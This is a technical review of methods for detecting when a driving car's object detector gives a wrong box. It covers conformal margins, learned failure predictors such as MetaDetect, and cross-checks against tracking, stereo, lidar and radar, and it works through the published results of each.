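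Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured what happens when exchangeability fails. They studied systems that accept or reject classifications, rather than systems that predict boxes. The guarantee is related: the error rate among accepted cases exceeds a set limit in at most 10% of trials. In simulations with six groups of data, the two tightest guaranteed methods exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test data came from all six groups. When the methods were calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, they exceeded it in 9% to 30% of trials.

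Most of the failures came from a few difficult groups. In tests on a detector of AI-generated images, one method with a guarantee never exceeded a 20% error limit when the test data included images from at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the limit in 21% of trials with images from two of them, and in every trial with images from all three.

Zhou and Wang also tried using the strictest threshold required by any calibration group. In the simulations with a 10% error limit, this reduced one method's failures from 27% of trials to 1%, but it also reduced the method's acceptance rate from 62% to 2%. The equivalent for boxes would be the widest margin required by any calibration group. This could make most boxes too large to use, and would still offer no guarantee for a group missing from the calibration data.

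### How wide is too wide?

Conformal prediction gives a margin without requiring a tolerance, but someone still has to decide whether the enlarged box is useful. If the original box fitted the object perfectly, adding the 12-pixel margin from the example would reduce its IoU with the object to 0.72 for a box of 100 by 200 pixels and to 0.28 for one of 20 by 40. A box twice as tall as it is wide would fall below an IoU of 0.5 if it were narrower than about 43 pixels.

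A distance requirement gives a more practical limit. For the camera described earlier, the feet of a pedestrian 60 metres away appear 25 pixels below the horizon. Moving the bottom of the box down by 12 pixels reduces the estimated distance to 1,500 / 37, or about 41 metres, which might make the car brake unnecessarily.

Suppose the engineer decides that 48 metres is the shortest distance estimate the system can use. The bottom edge can then move down by at most 6.25 pixels, and the system can raise an alarm whenever the margin is larger. The margin is like the protection level in satellite navigation, and the 6.25 pixels are like the alert limit. This limit on enlarging the box is separate from the tolerance for a box whose bottom edge is too high.

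A fixed margin of 12 pixels would trigger this alarm for every pedestrian at that distance, including those with perfect boxes. A scaled margin of 2σ can be more selective, because only boxes with σ above about 3.1 pixels trigger the alarm. The conformal calculation converts the requirement into an alarm threshold, but σ determines which boxes exceed it, so the alarm can distinguish good boxes from bad ones only if σ does.

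Rejecting the boxes with wide margins can also undermine the guarantee for the rest. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, and the system accepts 80% of boxes and rejects the other 20%. If 88% of the accepted boxes and 98% of the rejected ones contain their object, overall coverage is 90%, but the vehicle uses only the accepted boxes, which fall below the target.

An engineer can avoid this by first setting the cut-off for σ using separate images, then calculating the margin only from calibration boxes that pass it. The guarantee then applies to accepted boxes, as long as conditions stay the same. The new margin may be wider, so the engineer must check that it still meets the 6.25-pixel limit. If it does not, the engineer can start again with a stricter cut-off and fresh calibration data, accept a larger α, or improve the detector.

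## Can a second model learn to predict localisation failures?

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to choose the width of a margin. An engineer can also use those errors to train a second model to identify boxes that are likely to be wrong.

1. The engineer runs the finished detector on annotated images from outside its training set.
2. For each predicted box, the engineer records the IoU with the best-matching real object, or zero if there is none.
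3. The engineer also records information about the box that will still be available in operation, such as its confidence, its size or values from inside the network.
4. The second model learns to predict the IoU from this information.
5. In operation, the second model scores each new box without any annotations.

### Predicting the IoU or predicting failure

The second model can predict the IoU itself, so users can choose the tolerance when they apply the prediction. The same output can then serve a parking system that needs an IoU of 0.5 and a motorway system that needs 0.7.

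However, such a model usually predicts an average IoU, which does not determine the probability of failure. Suppose it predicts 0.6 for two kinds of box. Boxes of the first kind always have an IoU between 0.55 and 0.65. Two thirds of the second kind have an IoU of 0.9, and the other third lie on empty background, with an IoU of 0. The second kind fails a third of the time whether τ is 0.5 or 0.7, but the first kind never fails at τ = 0.5 and always fails at τ = 0.7.

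Alternatively, the second model can predict whether the IoU reaches τ. It then outputs a probability of failure, but its training labels depend on τ. If τ is 0.5, the labels don't distinguish an IoU of 0.05 from one of 0.49, or 0.51 from 0.95. Changing τ requires retraining the model, although the engineer can compute the new labels from the recorded IoUs without further annotation.

### MetaDetect

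Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann (2020), in *MetaDetect*, tested both kinds of prediction. Like BayesOD, their method uses the overlapping boxes that non-maximum suppression deletes.

1. The detector discards every candidate box whose confidence is below a cut-off.
2. Non-maximum suppression picks the final boxes. For each one, MetaDetect keeps the group of candidates that this step deleted in its favour.
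3. It describes each final box by 46 numbers plus one probability per class. They include the size of the group, the box's coordinates and confidence, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of the coordinates, confidences and overlaps within the group.
4. Two second models learn from these numbers. One predicts the IoU, and the other predicts whether it is at least 0.5.

Both models use gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. Gradient boosting did better than linear regression or a small neural network.

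The number of candidates in the group correlated with the IoU at 0.71, which supports the earlier guess that BayesOD benefited from the size of its groups. The detector's own confidence correlated with the IoU at 0.82. These correlations include boxes with a confidence as low as 0.01, many of which lie on background, so they partly reflect how well each measure separates objects from background.

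For the main test, Schubert and colleagues trained the detector YOLOv3 on most of KITTI's annotated images. They ran it on the remaining 2,000 and used half of the results to train the second models and half to test them. The table compares MetaDetect with a second model that receives only the confidence. R² is the share of the variation in IoU that the predictions account for. The area under the ROC curve is for the classifier, which predicts whether the IoU is at least 0.5.

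| Confidence cut-off | R², confidence only | R², MetaDetect | ROC area, confidence only | ROC area, MetaDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 78% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 62% | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 45% | 91.8% | 96.4% |

R² is probably higher at low cut-offs because the detector then outputs many boxes on background, whose IoU of zero is easy to predict. Suppose half of all boxes have an IoU of 0 and the other half average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model that only tells the two halves apart has an R² of 97%, even if it cannot distinguish an IoU of 0.7 from one of 0.9. For a vehicle that uses only confident boxes, the most relevant row is the one for a cut-off of 0.5, where MetaDetect accounts for less than half of the variation in IoU.

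The gain over the confidence alone is also smaller than it appears in the table. At a cut-off of 0.5, linear regression on the confidence alone reached an R² of 42%, compared with 40% for gradient boosting. Measured against the linear regression, the additional features add 3 percentage points instead of 5.

The highest figures in the paper, an R² of 92% and an ROC area of 99.9%, come from Faster R-CNN on KITTI. Schubert and colleagues used a ready-trained detector for that test and acknowledge that it may have overfitted its training data. They also kept boxes with a confidence as low as one in a million for the R² and one in a trillion for the ROC area. With a confidence cut-off of 0.1, the R² was 41%.

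### Confidence from gradients

During training, the gradient of the loss shows how each of the network's weights should change to bring its output closer to the annotation. *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors* (Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues, 2021) calculates a gradient in operation by treating the detector's own final box as the annotation. A large gradient means that the network would have to change a lot to agree fully with its own final box.

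The method compares the final box with candidate boxes of the same class that overlap it sufficiently, because comparing it only with itself would give a position error of zero. Suppose the final box has its left edge at 104 pixels. If two other candidates place the edge at 105 and 106, the gradient is small because the network would hardly need to change. The gradient is much larger if they place it at 118 and 126.

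For YOLOv3, the method calculates six gradients per box, one for each combination of the last two layers and three parts of the loss (position, class and whether there is an object). It summarises each gradient by six numbers, such as its mean and overall size. A gradient boosting model then learns to predict the IoU from these 36 numbers, and a separate model learns to predict whether the detection is correct.

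The table shows the R² for predicting the IoU of YOLOv3's boxes from different kinds of information.

| Information given to the second model | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 48.3% | 32.6% | 78.9% |
| Dropout | 61.6% | 43.9% | 82.1% |
| Ensemble | 61.5% | 43.5% | 84.2% |
| MetaDetect | 60.4% | 44.2% | 85.9% |
| Gradients | 62.5% | 44.9% | 85.4% |
| Dropout, ensemble and MetaDetect | 69.4% | 54.1% | 87.8% |
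| All of these, with gradients | 72.3% | 56.1% | 88.8% |

The four methods performed about equally well, but combining them helped considerably on Pascal VOC and COCO, so each must capture some information that the others miss. The combination requires a lot of computation because it needs several detectors and repeated dropout passes. Gradients alone require less, but they cannot be calculated until the detector has finished, which delays the score.

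Riedlinger and colleagues also counted errors on KITTI's pedestrians, who are much rarer than cars. When they allowed the system to miss about 100 of the 1,152 pedestrians, filtering detections by MetaDetect or by gradients left almost 100 fewer false detections than filtering by the detector's confidence, and the full combination left about 250 fewer. This test judged whether each prediction was correct overall, so it does not isolate badly placed boxes.

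### Predicting the type of error

Of the methods here, only that of Nakaya and colleagues treats localisation errors separately. For each box, it estimates the probability of a correct detection and of each of the five errors in Bolya and colleagues' scheme that involve a box. It also uses that scheme's IoU limits, so the tolerance is part of the training labels.

Nakaya and colleagues used 1,500 annotated images, with 750 to fit the estimator, 375 to tune it and 375 to test it. For each box, the estimator receives the detector's internal values for the area within the box and for a ring around it, along with the detector's output, the size of the box and its distance from neighbouring boxes. The ring may help because it can contain part of an object that the box cuts off.

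The researchers compared this estimator with one that lacked the internal values, using a small YOLO detector on COCO and BDD100K. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, adjusted so that random scores get 0 and perfect scores get 1. The internal values improved the average of this measure over the error types in 15 of 16 conditions (two datasets, two random starting points and four stages of training). The table shows the result for each type of error.

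| Error type | Conditions in which internal values helped |
|---|---|
| Localisation | 16 of 16 |
| Duplicate | 16 of 16 |
| Background | 16 of 16 |
| Class and localisation | 12 of 16 |
| Classification | 2 of 16 |

The 16 conditions were not independent tests, since the four stages reused the same test images. The probabilities also did not become reliably more accurate, as three measures of their accuracy improved in only three to five conditions. An engineer could use the probabilities to rank boxes but should not compare them directly with a risk limit of, say, 10%.

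The work aimed to choose which images people should annotate next, and its conditions differ from those in a vehicle. The detectors had learned from at most a quarter of the available images. They also kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001, so there were many errors. In one comparison, the selected images averaged more than 80 errors each. The estimate also leaves out missed objects, because they have no box to score.

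### A monitor for steering

The same approach works for other continuous outputs. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied it to PilotNet, a network that converts a camera image into a steering angle. They trained a second network to predict the difference between PilotNet's angle and the recorded one. Its input was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the scene that most influenced PilotNet's output.

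The second network predicts the size of the error, so its training needed no tolerance. The researchers needed one to evaluate the network as a monitor, so they defined a failure as an error above five degrees. They took this limit from *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2018), in which Hecker, Dai and Van Gool trained a model to predict where a driving network would differ from a human driver.

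| Steering angle | Failures detected from saliency maps | Failures detected from camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0° to 30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30° to 60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60° to 90° | 68% | 68% |

The table cannot show whether the monitor is useful, because the paper gives no false-alarm rates and a monitor that always raised the alarm would detect 100% of failures. The table does suggest that saliency maps help on gentle curves. The fixed limit also does not account for speed, even though the same steering error moves a fast car out of its lane sooner than a slow one.

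Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, present this design as a less computationally demanding alternative to dropout. They cite a dropout monitor that needed 128 passes per image for the same steering network.

### Monitors for whole images and missed objects

A second model can also judge an entire image, so it can react to objects that have no box. For example, it can predict the detector's average precision on the image. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes work by Rahman et al. that estimates this score from the detector's internal values.

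A single missed object may hardly change the score. Suppose an image contains ten cars and one pedestrian, and the detector finds nine of the cars and the pedestrian without any false detections. Its average precision is 90% for cars and 100% for pedestrians, or 95% overall. A monitor that raises an alarm when the overall score falls below 90% would accept this image.

In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) avoid this problem by training their model to predict whether the detector missed at least one object. The model averages the detector's internal values over the whole image at four layers and learns how much weight to give each layer. On KITTI, its area under the ROC curve was 91% for the detector DETR and 84% for Faster R-CNN. On the more varied BDD100K, it was 80% and 72% respectively.

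TRIM makes a similar prediction for a lidar detector, using a short sequence of recent measurements. It covers a corridor 50 metres ahead of the vehicle and 5.5 metres to either side. Using four successive frames instead of one raised the area under the ROC curve from 68.6% to 70.4%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, TRIM also raised an alarm on 76% of the other frames. Only about 15% of the test frames had a missed object, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

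Both monitors count a badly placed box as a missed object. In Keser and Knoll's test, an object is missed if no box of the right class reaches an IoU of 0.5 with it. In TRIM's, it is missed if no box of the right class lies within 3 metres of it. Users therefore cannot tell from an alarm whether the detector overlooked a pedestrian or misplaced the box. Yatbaz and colleagues also cite a method by Yang et al. that predicts which individual objects a detector is likely to miss.

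| Method | What it predicts | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDetect and gradients | IoU or correctness of each output box | The suspect box |
| Nakaya and colleagues | Type of error for each output box | The suspect box |
| Rahman et al. | Average precision | Only the affected images |
| Keser and Knoll | Whether the detector missed any object | Only the affected image |
| TRIM | Whether the detector missed any object in the corridor | Only the affected frame |
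| Yang et al. | Which objects the detector is likely to miss | Individual objects |

### Too few failures to learn from

A better detector produces fewer failures on which to train the second model. In the filtering study by Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, a detector on KITTI made only two false detections for every 100 correct ones. At that rate, collecting 1,000 false detections would require 51,000 detected boxes. With five boxes per image, that is about 10,200 images, more than the 7,481 annotated images in KITTI. Only some of those false detections would be localisation errors.

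The detector makes unusually few errors on its own training images, so reusing them gives the second model too few failures to learn from. Mohseni and colleagues deliberately trained their steering network weakly, because they expected a highly accurate one to reveal too little about its weaknesses. Lowering the confidence cut-off, as in MetaDetect, also produces more failures. In both cases, the second model learns from errors that may differ from those of the final system. For example, a weakly trained detector might misplace boxes on ordinary cars, while the finished one misplaces them only on overturned trucks.

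One of Keser and Knoll's weaker results was with DETR on KITTI, where their model failed to flag 21% of the images with a missed object, compared with 6% for simpler models that used only the last layer. They suggest that DETR was so accurate that it left few such images. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other figures. One of the simpler models flagged 94% of these images, with an F1 score of 0.95 and an area under the ROC curve of 89%. If the F1 score refers to images with a missed object, those three values are possible only if such images made up at least 59% of the test set.

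Some recorded failures are annotation errors. Schubert and colleagues show boxes around real objects that nobody had annotated, so their recorded IoU was zero. MetaDetect rated these boxes as probably correct, which counted against it in the test. Keser and Knoll found false alarms on images with unannotated vehicles or bicycles, and suggest that their monitor may reveal gaps in the annotations. But the detector had found these objects, so the alarms were still wrong.

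### Shared blind spots

A second model learns from annotations how wrong the detector was, so it can predict errors that an ensemble might miss because its members all share them. If a detector always ends the boxes around vans too high, the second model can learn that boxes of this class and shape tend to have a low IoU.

A second model still depends on information from the detector, which may look the same for a good box and a bad one. Riedlinger and colleagues note that their gradient is small whenever the network strongly favours one answer, whether or not that answer is right. If all the candidates around two pedestrians give the same wide box, both the gradients and MetaDetect's measures of spread will look like those of a good detection. The second model could then detect the error only from other features, such as an unusual width.

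The steering monitor may have inherited PilotNet's weaknesses, because it had the same design and started from PilotNet's trained image-processing layers. It predicted the size of PilotNet's errors least accurately on sharp turns, where PilotNet steered worst. However, larger errors are also harder to predict precisely, so this result does not prove that the two networks shared a weakness.

### New detectors and new conditions

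Updating the detector can change what the second model's inputs mean. A new version may produce fewer candidates for each object or give higher confidences to the same boxes. Detectors that skip non-maximum suppression have no deleted candidates, so MetaDetect would lose most of its features. After each update, the engineer has to run the new detector on annotated images and retrain the second model.

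The most useful features also vary with the data. With Faster R-CNN, Keser and Knoll's model gave the most weight to the second of four layers on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K. A model fitted to one dataset could therefore rely on the wrong layer when applied to the other, although Keser and Knoll did not test this.

There is little direct evidence on how well a second model works when conditions change. Nakaya and colleagues did not test this, and Riedlinger and colleagues call for such tests before anyone uses their method in a safety-critical system. The closest evidence is from Beemelmanns and colleagues, whose variance corrections for each class lost most of their benefit when the detector moved from Boston to Singapore. A second model fits many more features to past errors, so it could lose at least as much of its benefit. To guard against this, an engineer needs annotated failures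 from each new city, season or camera, which may take a long time to collect if the detector is good.

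## Can comparison with other frames, sensors and rules expose a bad box?

A second model that learns from a detector's errors still gets most of its information from that detector. A monitor can instead compare each box with earlier video frames, another sensor, or a rule about what real objects look like. This can expose errors in boxes that the detector rates as certain. It can also reveal missed objects without the learned monitors described above, because another source may show an object where the detector has drawn no box.

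### How much disagreement is normal?

Suppose a camera and a lidar both locate the left edge of a pedestrian, with both positions converted to image pixels. Their errors are independent and Gaussian, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 pixels. The variances add up to 9 + 16 = 25, so the difference between the two positions has a standard deviation of 5 pixels. A difference of 5 pixels is weak evidence of a fault, since 32% of differences are at least that large when both sensors are working normally.

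The engineer has to choose how much disagreement triggers an alarm. The table shows what happens if one sensor develops an additional constant error of 10 or 20 pixels.

| Limit on disagreement | False alarms | 10-pixel faults caught | 20-pixel faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 32% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 9.8 pixels | 5% | 52% | 98% |
| 12.9 pixels | 1% | 28% | 92% |

This limit differs from the tolerance ε, which applies to the error of one box. If the system needs edges accurate to 5 pixels, this pair of sensors cannot enforce that without frequent false alarms. Misalignment makes this worse, since turning the lidar by half a degree relative to the camera described earlier adds about 9 pixels of disagreement even when neither sensor has made an error.

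### Earlier frames and a second camera

A tracker follows objects from frame to frame and predicts where each box should appear next. If a box's left edge was at 100, 106 and 112 pixels in the last three frames, steady motion would put it at 118 in the next. A new box with its edge at 135 is suspect, but a pedestrian who suddenly starts running also departs from the prediction, so the allowed gap between prediction and detection has to be wide enough for real changes in motion.

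A stereo pair allows a similar check at a single moment. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the images from two side-by-side cameras, and the difference is called disparity. If the cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the disparity is 500 / Z pixels for an object Z metres away, or 25 pixels at 20 metres. Shifting a box from one image by the disparity shows where it should be in the other.

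Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, used both checks to find cars that a detector had missed.

1. The detector processes the images from both cameras, and the system keeps the confident boxes.
2. A tracker uses boxes from earlier frames to predict boxes in the current left image.
3. Separately, a stereo algorithm estimates the disparity of each pixel. The system shifts each box from the right image by the median disparity inside it.
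4. The system pairs the tracked boxes, and separately the shifted ones, with the detector's boxes in the left image. Each pair must have an IoU of at least 0.5.
5. Any tracked or shifted box without a partner is a possible missed car. A random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, judges whether the car is real from features such as the box's position, size and overlap with other boxes.

The forest is needed because trackers drift, disparity estimates are poor for small objects, and a car visible to one camera may be hidden from the other. The researchers trained the whole system on images from a video game and tested it on KITTI's real driving scenes. The table gives the average precision, out of 100, for picking out real misses among the unpaired boxes.

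| Detector | Tracker, no forest | Tracker with forest | Stereo, no forest | Stereo with forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 65 | 87 | 59 | 77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 71 | 92 | 54 | 82 |
| RRC | 87 | 94 | 81 | 88 |

If the detector misses a car in every frame and in both images, there is no unpaired box to judge, so a score of 94 does not mean that the system found 94% of the missed cars. Timing also matters. In Ramanagopal and colleagues' example of a car pulling out of a driveway, a detection ten frames late may come after the collision.

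The two checks found mostly different errors. With RRC, the most accurate of the three detectors, the tracker flagged 1,335 missed cars and the stereo check flagged 1,509, but both flagged only 493 of the same cars. Adding the flagged cars to RRC's output raised its F1 score from 84.0% to 87.5%. For this last test, Ramanagopal and colleagues lowered the minimum IoU from 0.7 to 0.5 because tracking and shifting can misplace a box. These boxes are therefore a poor reference for checking whether the detector meets a stricter tolerance.

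The study counted only missed cars. A badly misplaced box could also leave a tracked box unmatched, but the system would then report a missed car. Less severe errors can go undetected. For example, if a car is 100 pixels wide, the tracker's box is 20 pixels too far right and the detector's is 50 pixels too far right, the IoU between the two boxes is 0.54. They count as a match, although the detector's box has an IoU of only 0.33 with the car.

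### Finding out which source is wrong

A disagreement between two sources does not by itself show which one is wrong. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) addresses this with a diagnostic graph, a method from the 1960s for finding faulty processors in a computer. Each component is a node, and each test of whether two components agree is an edge between them. The pattern of failed tests points to the faulty component, as in this example with three sensors.

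| Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Explanation with at most one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Agree | No fault |
| Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera |
| Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Lidar |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Radar |

If the lidar and radar make the same error, the pattern is the one for a faulty camera. The method therefore needs a limit on how many components can be faulty at once. In the general version, each test has a direction, with one component judging another, and a faulty component's judgements may be right or wrong. A graph of n components can always identify up to t faulty ones if and only if:

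- n is at least 2t + 1, so the sound components are in the majority
- at least t other components test each component
- for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p components tests more than p components outside the group

Suppose five components form a ring in which 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and so on until 5 tests 1. Five components would be enough to identify two faults, but only one component tests each of them, so the ring is guaranteed to identify only one fault. For example, suppose 5 reports a fault in 1, 2 reports a fault in 3, and the other tests pass. If two components are faulty, they could be 1 and 3, or they could be 1 and 2, with 2 wrongly reporting a fault in 3.

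### An experiment with camera, lidar and radar

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, applied a more detailed graph to Apollo, the self-driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Instead of linking whole components, this graph links each test to the particular failures that could cause it to fail. The researchers compared four sets of detected obstacles, from the camera, the lidar, the radar and a fusion step that combines them. These form six pairs, and each pair has three tests, making 18 in total:

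- The detection test fails if the two sources report different numbers of obstacles in the area that both can see.
- The position test pairs up the nearest obstacles and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart.
- The class test fails if paired obstacles have different labels.

The test that fails does not always match the type of error. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a non-existent obstacle elsewhere, the detection test passes because both sources have the same number of obstacles. The position test may then pair the real pedestrian with the false obstacle and report a misplaced object.

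The 2.5-metre limit on disagreement between the sensors also differs from a 2.5-metre tolerance on each sensor's error. If the camera places a pedestrian 4 metres too far away and the lidar 2 metres too far, their estimates differ by only 2 metres and pass. If one is 1.5 metres too far and the other 1.5 metres too near, the estimates differ by 3 metres and fail, even though both meet the tolerance.

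One method interprets the 18 results by looking for the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests. A probabilistic method also learns how reliable each test is. Suppose a test covers two outputs, with a 90% chance of catching a fault in either one and a 5% chance of a false alarm from each sound output. With no fault, it fails 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. With one fault, it fails 90.5% of the time. If one of the outputs is faulty in 5% of cases and both never are, only about a third of failed tests indicate a real fault. The probabilistic method may therefore treat a single failed test as a false alarm.

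Antonante and colleagues simulated ten driving scenarios, including an overturned truck and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. They compared their methods with a simple rule that attributes each failed test to the less reliable source, according to a ranking fixed in advance.

| Method | Correct about outputs | Correct about components | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% |
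| Smallest set of faults | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
| Blame the less reliable source | 94.7% | 85.6% | 92.4% |

The paper's text reports 96.7% as the overall accuracy, but in its table that figure is for outputs only. The probabilistic method's overall accuracy is less than one percentage point higher than the simple rule's. Accuracy also counts correct judgements that a failure is absent. The probabilistic method's recall was only 67%, so it missed about a third of the failures, and its precision was 85%. In deciding only whether anything was wrong, it was right 77% of the time, averaged over outputs and components, compared with 89% for each of the other two methods.

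The number of failures that the graph can guarantee to identify depends on the reliability of its tests.

| Assumption about each test | Simultaneous failures it can always identify |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever any failure it covers is present | 5 |
| It may pass if all the failures it covers are present | 3 |
| It may pass whenever a failure is present | 0 |

The smallest-set method used the last assumption in the experiment, so it came with no guarantee.

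### Rules for plausible boxes

A rule can check a box even with only one sensor. Naik and colleagues derive such rules automatically from annotated images. For each class, they divide the boxes into four groups by one property, such as area, and find the range of a second property that contains 98% of each group. They learned 252 rules from KITTI, covering the size, shape and position of objects in seven classes. One rule relates the area of a person's box to its vertical position, in pixels from the top of the image.

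| Area of the box in square pixels | Permitted vertical position |
|---|---|
| Below 4,172 | 303 to 514 |
| 4,172 to 13,680 | 349 to 513 |
| 13,680 to 47,796 | 393 to 542 |
| 47,796 or more | 407 to 764 |

The rule makes sense because people close to the camera look larger and their feet appear lower in the image. Naik and colleagues report that 92% of the predictions that broke it were errors. They found the rule by training a simple model to predict errors from rule violations, and they present it as an example of a rule whose violations are associated with errors, so the other 251 may be less informative. They do not state how many predictions broke the rule, which test images they used, or what share of all person predictions were wrong. The 92% is a precision, so it does not measure how many of the errors the rule catches, and those errors may include wrong labels as well as bad boxes.

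Combining many rules increases the number of false alarms. Each class has 36 rules, and each rule excludes about 2% of the training boxes by design. If violations were independent, 52% of correct boxes would break at least one rule. The real share should be lower because many rules overlap, but it could still be far above 2%.

The number of violations is also a poor guide to a detector's accuracy. Naik and colleagues took a detector trained on KITTI and tested it on images from KITTI and from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes taken with other cameras.

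| Test images | Rule violations per image | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 7.8 | 44.2 |
| Cityscapes | 15.3 | 56.2 |
| Cityscapes with artificial rain | 16.2 | 25.5 |

Violations doubled on Cityscapes even though the detector scored higher there. In the rain, its score fell by more than half, but violations barely rose. The number of objects per image affects these counts, and a rule about vertical position also depends on how the camera is mounted.

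The 98% range limits how unusual a box may be but does not limit its error. A correct box around a crouching person may break a rule, and a box that cuts off a pedestrian's feet may satisfy all of them. The learned range for a car's aspect ratio is 0.07 to 2.77, which excludes only extreme shapes. Rules are more useful against gross errors, such as the box around two pedestrians that an IoU threshold of 0.5 can accept.

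Rules on motion can be stricter but are sensitive to noise. With the camera from the earlier distance example, moving the bottom of a box up by 5 pixels changes a pedestrian's estimated distance from 60 to 75 metres. If the frames are a tenth of a second apart, the pedestrian appears to move at 150 metres per second. But an ordinary fluctuation of 1 pixel changes the distance to 62.5 metres and implies a speed of 25 metres per second, which is also impossible on foot. The engineer must therefore either average over several frames or tolerate jumps of a few pixels. Neither method detects a box that is 5 pixels too high in every frame, because the pedestrian then appears to move normally at the wrong distance.

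### When sources are wrong together

Yatbaz and colleagues point out that looking for inconsistencies works only if enough decisions are correct to expose the wrong ones. In the two-sensor example, a correlation of 0.8 between the errors would reduce the standard deviation of the difference from 5 to 2.4 pixels. The sensors would agree more closely, although neither would be more accurate. A 30-pixel error shared by both sensors would not show up in the difference.

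Antonante and colleagues observed such a failure in a separate simulation of a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer and the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, when the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The camera and lidar both missed it, so every test passed and the monitor reported no fault until the radar detected the deer again. In ten further runs with different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

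Ferreira and colleagues describe external monitors as acting independently of the model they check, but a monitor with an independent design may still make the same errors as the model. A tracker starts from the detector's boxes, so if the detector merges two pedestrians in every frame, the tracker will predict a merged box too. In a stereo pair, the same network processes two nearly identical images, so it can make the same error in both. Cameras, lidar and radar have less in common, but heavy fog can impair both cameras and lidar. Half of the 18 tests in the Apollo experiment compare a sensor with the fused output, which partly depends on that sensor.

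The experiments give only limited support for assuming that the sources are independent. The tracker and the stereo check find few of the same errors, so they are useful together, but neither can flag a car that the detector misses in every frame and both images. Leaving out such cars makes the sources look more independent than they are. The Apollo results come from a simulator, whose fog and rain may not affect the sensors as real weather does, and Antonante and colleagues leave tests on real data to future work.

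Assuming that sensors fail independently can greatly lower the estimated risk. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same pedestrian in 0.01% of cases. If the lidar also fails in half of the cases where the camera does, they both miss 0.5%, or 50 times as many. Confirming the 0.01% figure at the 95% confidence level used earlier would take about 30,000 independent annotated pedestrians without a joint miss.
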